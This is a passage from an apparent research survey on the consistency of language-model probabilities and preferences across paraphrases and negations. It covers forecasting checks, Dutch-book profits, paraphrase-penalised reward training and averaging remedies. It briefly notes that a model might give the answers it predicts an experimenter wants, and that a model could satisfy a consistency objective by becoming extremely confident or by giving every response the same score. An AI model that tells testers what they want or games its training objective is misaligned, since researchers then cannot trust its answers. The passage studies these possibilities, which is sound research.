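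Studies of forecasting concern probabilities, but they separate paraphrase from logic more clearly. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked models about related events in separate queries. Their paraphrase check requires equal probabilities for two wordings of a question, and their negation check requires the probabilities of P and not-P to sum to 1. A forecaster that passed the negation check for every sentence would also give "not not P" the same probability as P, because 1 − (1 − p) = p, where p is the probability of P. On questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's o1-mini failed the negation check for 58% of pairs and the paraphrase check for 56%. A pair counted as a failure if its forecasts were at least as inconsistent as giving 0.5 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation.

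Later models still make such mistakes. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the probabilities of various stock returns and calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee from the answers. The profit ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B to about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. One model assigned probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two non-overlapping ranges of returns, but assigned 0.8167 to the combined range instead of the sum, 0.7833. Such errors also affect any desirabilities calculated from the probabilities.

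### Showing a model the equivalence

An experimenter can distinguish belief-based differences from outright ones only by showing the model that two sentences are equivalent and then asking it to evaluate them again. Wang and Zhang used a new session for every answer, and Wu and colleagues scored each version of a text separately, so we can't tell from their results which kind of difference they found.

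Some forecasting experiments come closer. In one condition, Andrews and Sarkar asked about an event and its complement in the same query, so the model saw both but was not told how they were related. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, began with forecasts that GPT-5.1 had made separately for clusters of related questions. When a language model reconciled these forecasts without any special training, no violations remained in the two groups of checks they compared. This suggests that much of the inconsistency comes from considering questions one at a time. But a model that makes probabilities consistent on request would not necessarily give up a preference.

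To test this directly, an experimenter could ask a model to compare each of two equivalent outcomes with the same third outcome, show it a short proof of the equivalence, and then repeat the questions. Other trials should use an irrelevant proof of the same length, because Andrews and Sarkar found that irrelevant details in a prompt can increase incoherence tenfold. Even if the model's answers about the two outcomes matched only after the relevant proof, it might be giving the answers it predicts the experimenter wants. The test is harder to apply to a reward model. If the proof were added to the prompt, the model would be scoring the response as an answer to a different prompt, so the score could change for other reasons.

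### Training and averaging

Wu and colleagues tried to make a reward model less sensitive to wording by penalising it for scoring paraphrases differently. If s is the human score for a response y, and y′ is a paraphrase of y, training minimises the average of

[r(x, y) − s]² + α · [r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]²

They set α to 10, so a difference of one point between two wordings adds 10 to the penalty. The table shows how the resulting model and one trained in the ordinary way each did on the original pairs and the changed ones.

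| Type of pair | Original, ordinary training | Original, with penalty | Changed, ordinary training | Changed, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

In both kinds of chat, the penalty roughly halved the accuracy lost through rewording. It also helped with changes that the model had not seen in training. However, it lowered accuracy on the original pairs by 1.7 to 5.7 percentage points, and for safety it lowered accuracy on the changed pairs too. Some loss is unsurprising, since a model could avoid the penalty entirely by giving every response the same score.

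Training can make a model more consistent across paraphrases but less consistent across negations. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on forecasting questions reduced the paraphrase violations of a small model, Qwen3-8B, by 33% but increased its negation violations by 46%. Developers can instead penalise logical inconsistency directly. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), a median measure of negation incoherence was 0.0015 after training against a simulated trader, compared with 0.282 in the control model. Another part of the training objective alone reduced it to 0.118. The paper warns that a model can also score well by becoming extremely confident. A model that gives every claim a probability of 0 or 1, and its negation the other value, passes the negation check however often it is wrong.

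Averaging over wordings needs no training, but it can leave a model's answers just as inconsistent. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a forecaster gives a question 0.5, a paraphrase 0.6 and a paraphrase of the paraphrase 0.7. Averaging each of the first two with its own paraphrase gives about 0.55 and 0.65, which are as far apart as before. Consistent answers would require averaging over the same set of wordings each time, and no set includes them all. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that repeatedly combines its answers to related questions in this way. It became more consistent on the checks it used, but not reliably on others, and its accuracy didn't reliably improve.

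Yuan and colleagues compared several remedies using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0). Averaging ten runs of the same question improved the score by 6.6% and reduced violations of the rule that the probabilities of exclusive and exhaustive possibilities sum to 1 by 42%. But averaging mainly removes random variation, not the steady effect of a particular wording. Adjusting the forecasts to a nearby consistent set removed every violation but improved the score by only 2.8%. Using an untrained language model to reconcile the forecasts made the score 4.0% worse.

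Their own method did better on accuracy. They trained a smaller model to revise each forecast after reading the forecasts and reasoning for a cluster of related questions. The Brier score improved by 9.3% and the negation error fell by 89%. However, someone has to generate the related questions, run the original forecaster on all of them and specify how they are related, and the method covers only three kinds of relation. It would therefore not help with an equivalence that nobody had noticed.

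### Whether the answers express a preference

A reward model's scores affect training whether or not they express a preference. A language model's answers, however, may be only responses to the prompt, with no preference to measure. *Style over Story* (2025) describes sensitivity to small changes in phrasing as a central concern in measuring preferences. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), changing the language of a political questionnaire shifted GPT-3.5's score on the economic scale by 2.125 points, while paraphrasing the questionnaire shifted it by −0.031. Monetary values can also be unstable. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) inferred how much models would pay for features of a hotel room. Gemini 3.1 Pro's figures changed little when the researchers rephrased the scenarios, but Llama 3.3 70B's varied widely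 and were sometimes negative.

Some apparent inconsistencies may simply reflect indifference. GPT-4o picked whichever option was labeled "A" when asked to choose between $3,000 and a car. Mazeika and colleagues found that it chose the money in both orders when they raised the amount to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they lowered it to $1,000. They concluded that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference in a forced choice. This seems plausible. If so, averaging over the two orders correctly gives each option a probability of one half.

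The best reply to the objection is that some choices stay the same when the prompt is reworded. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested four models on 262 prompts and checked paraphrases of them, including one about whether to shelter a dog or a watercolour from the rain first. Paraphrasing produced no statistically reliable change in the choices. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B made 63,000 choices between countries under each of two wordings of the instructions. The wording mattered far less than the kind of text the model was writing, such as a news article or a Reddit post. A critic could still say that the choices depend on the prompt, because it sets the kind of text. But people also express different preferences to different audiences, and this doesn't show that they have none.

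If a model's choice is stable under paraphrase, it probably doesn't depend on the exact string, but it might still change under some other equivalent description. The paraphrases about the dog raise the same considerations, whereas "lives saved" and "lives lost" draw attention to different ones. A model could choose consistently across the dog paraphrases but not between "lives saved" and "lives lost" if its choices depended on the topics a text brings up, as in Berto and Özgün's account of framing in people. A theory of such a model's choices might need to distinguish topics, but not every string of words.
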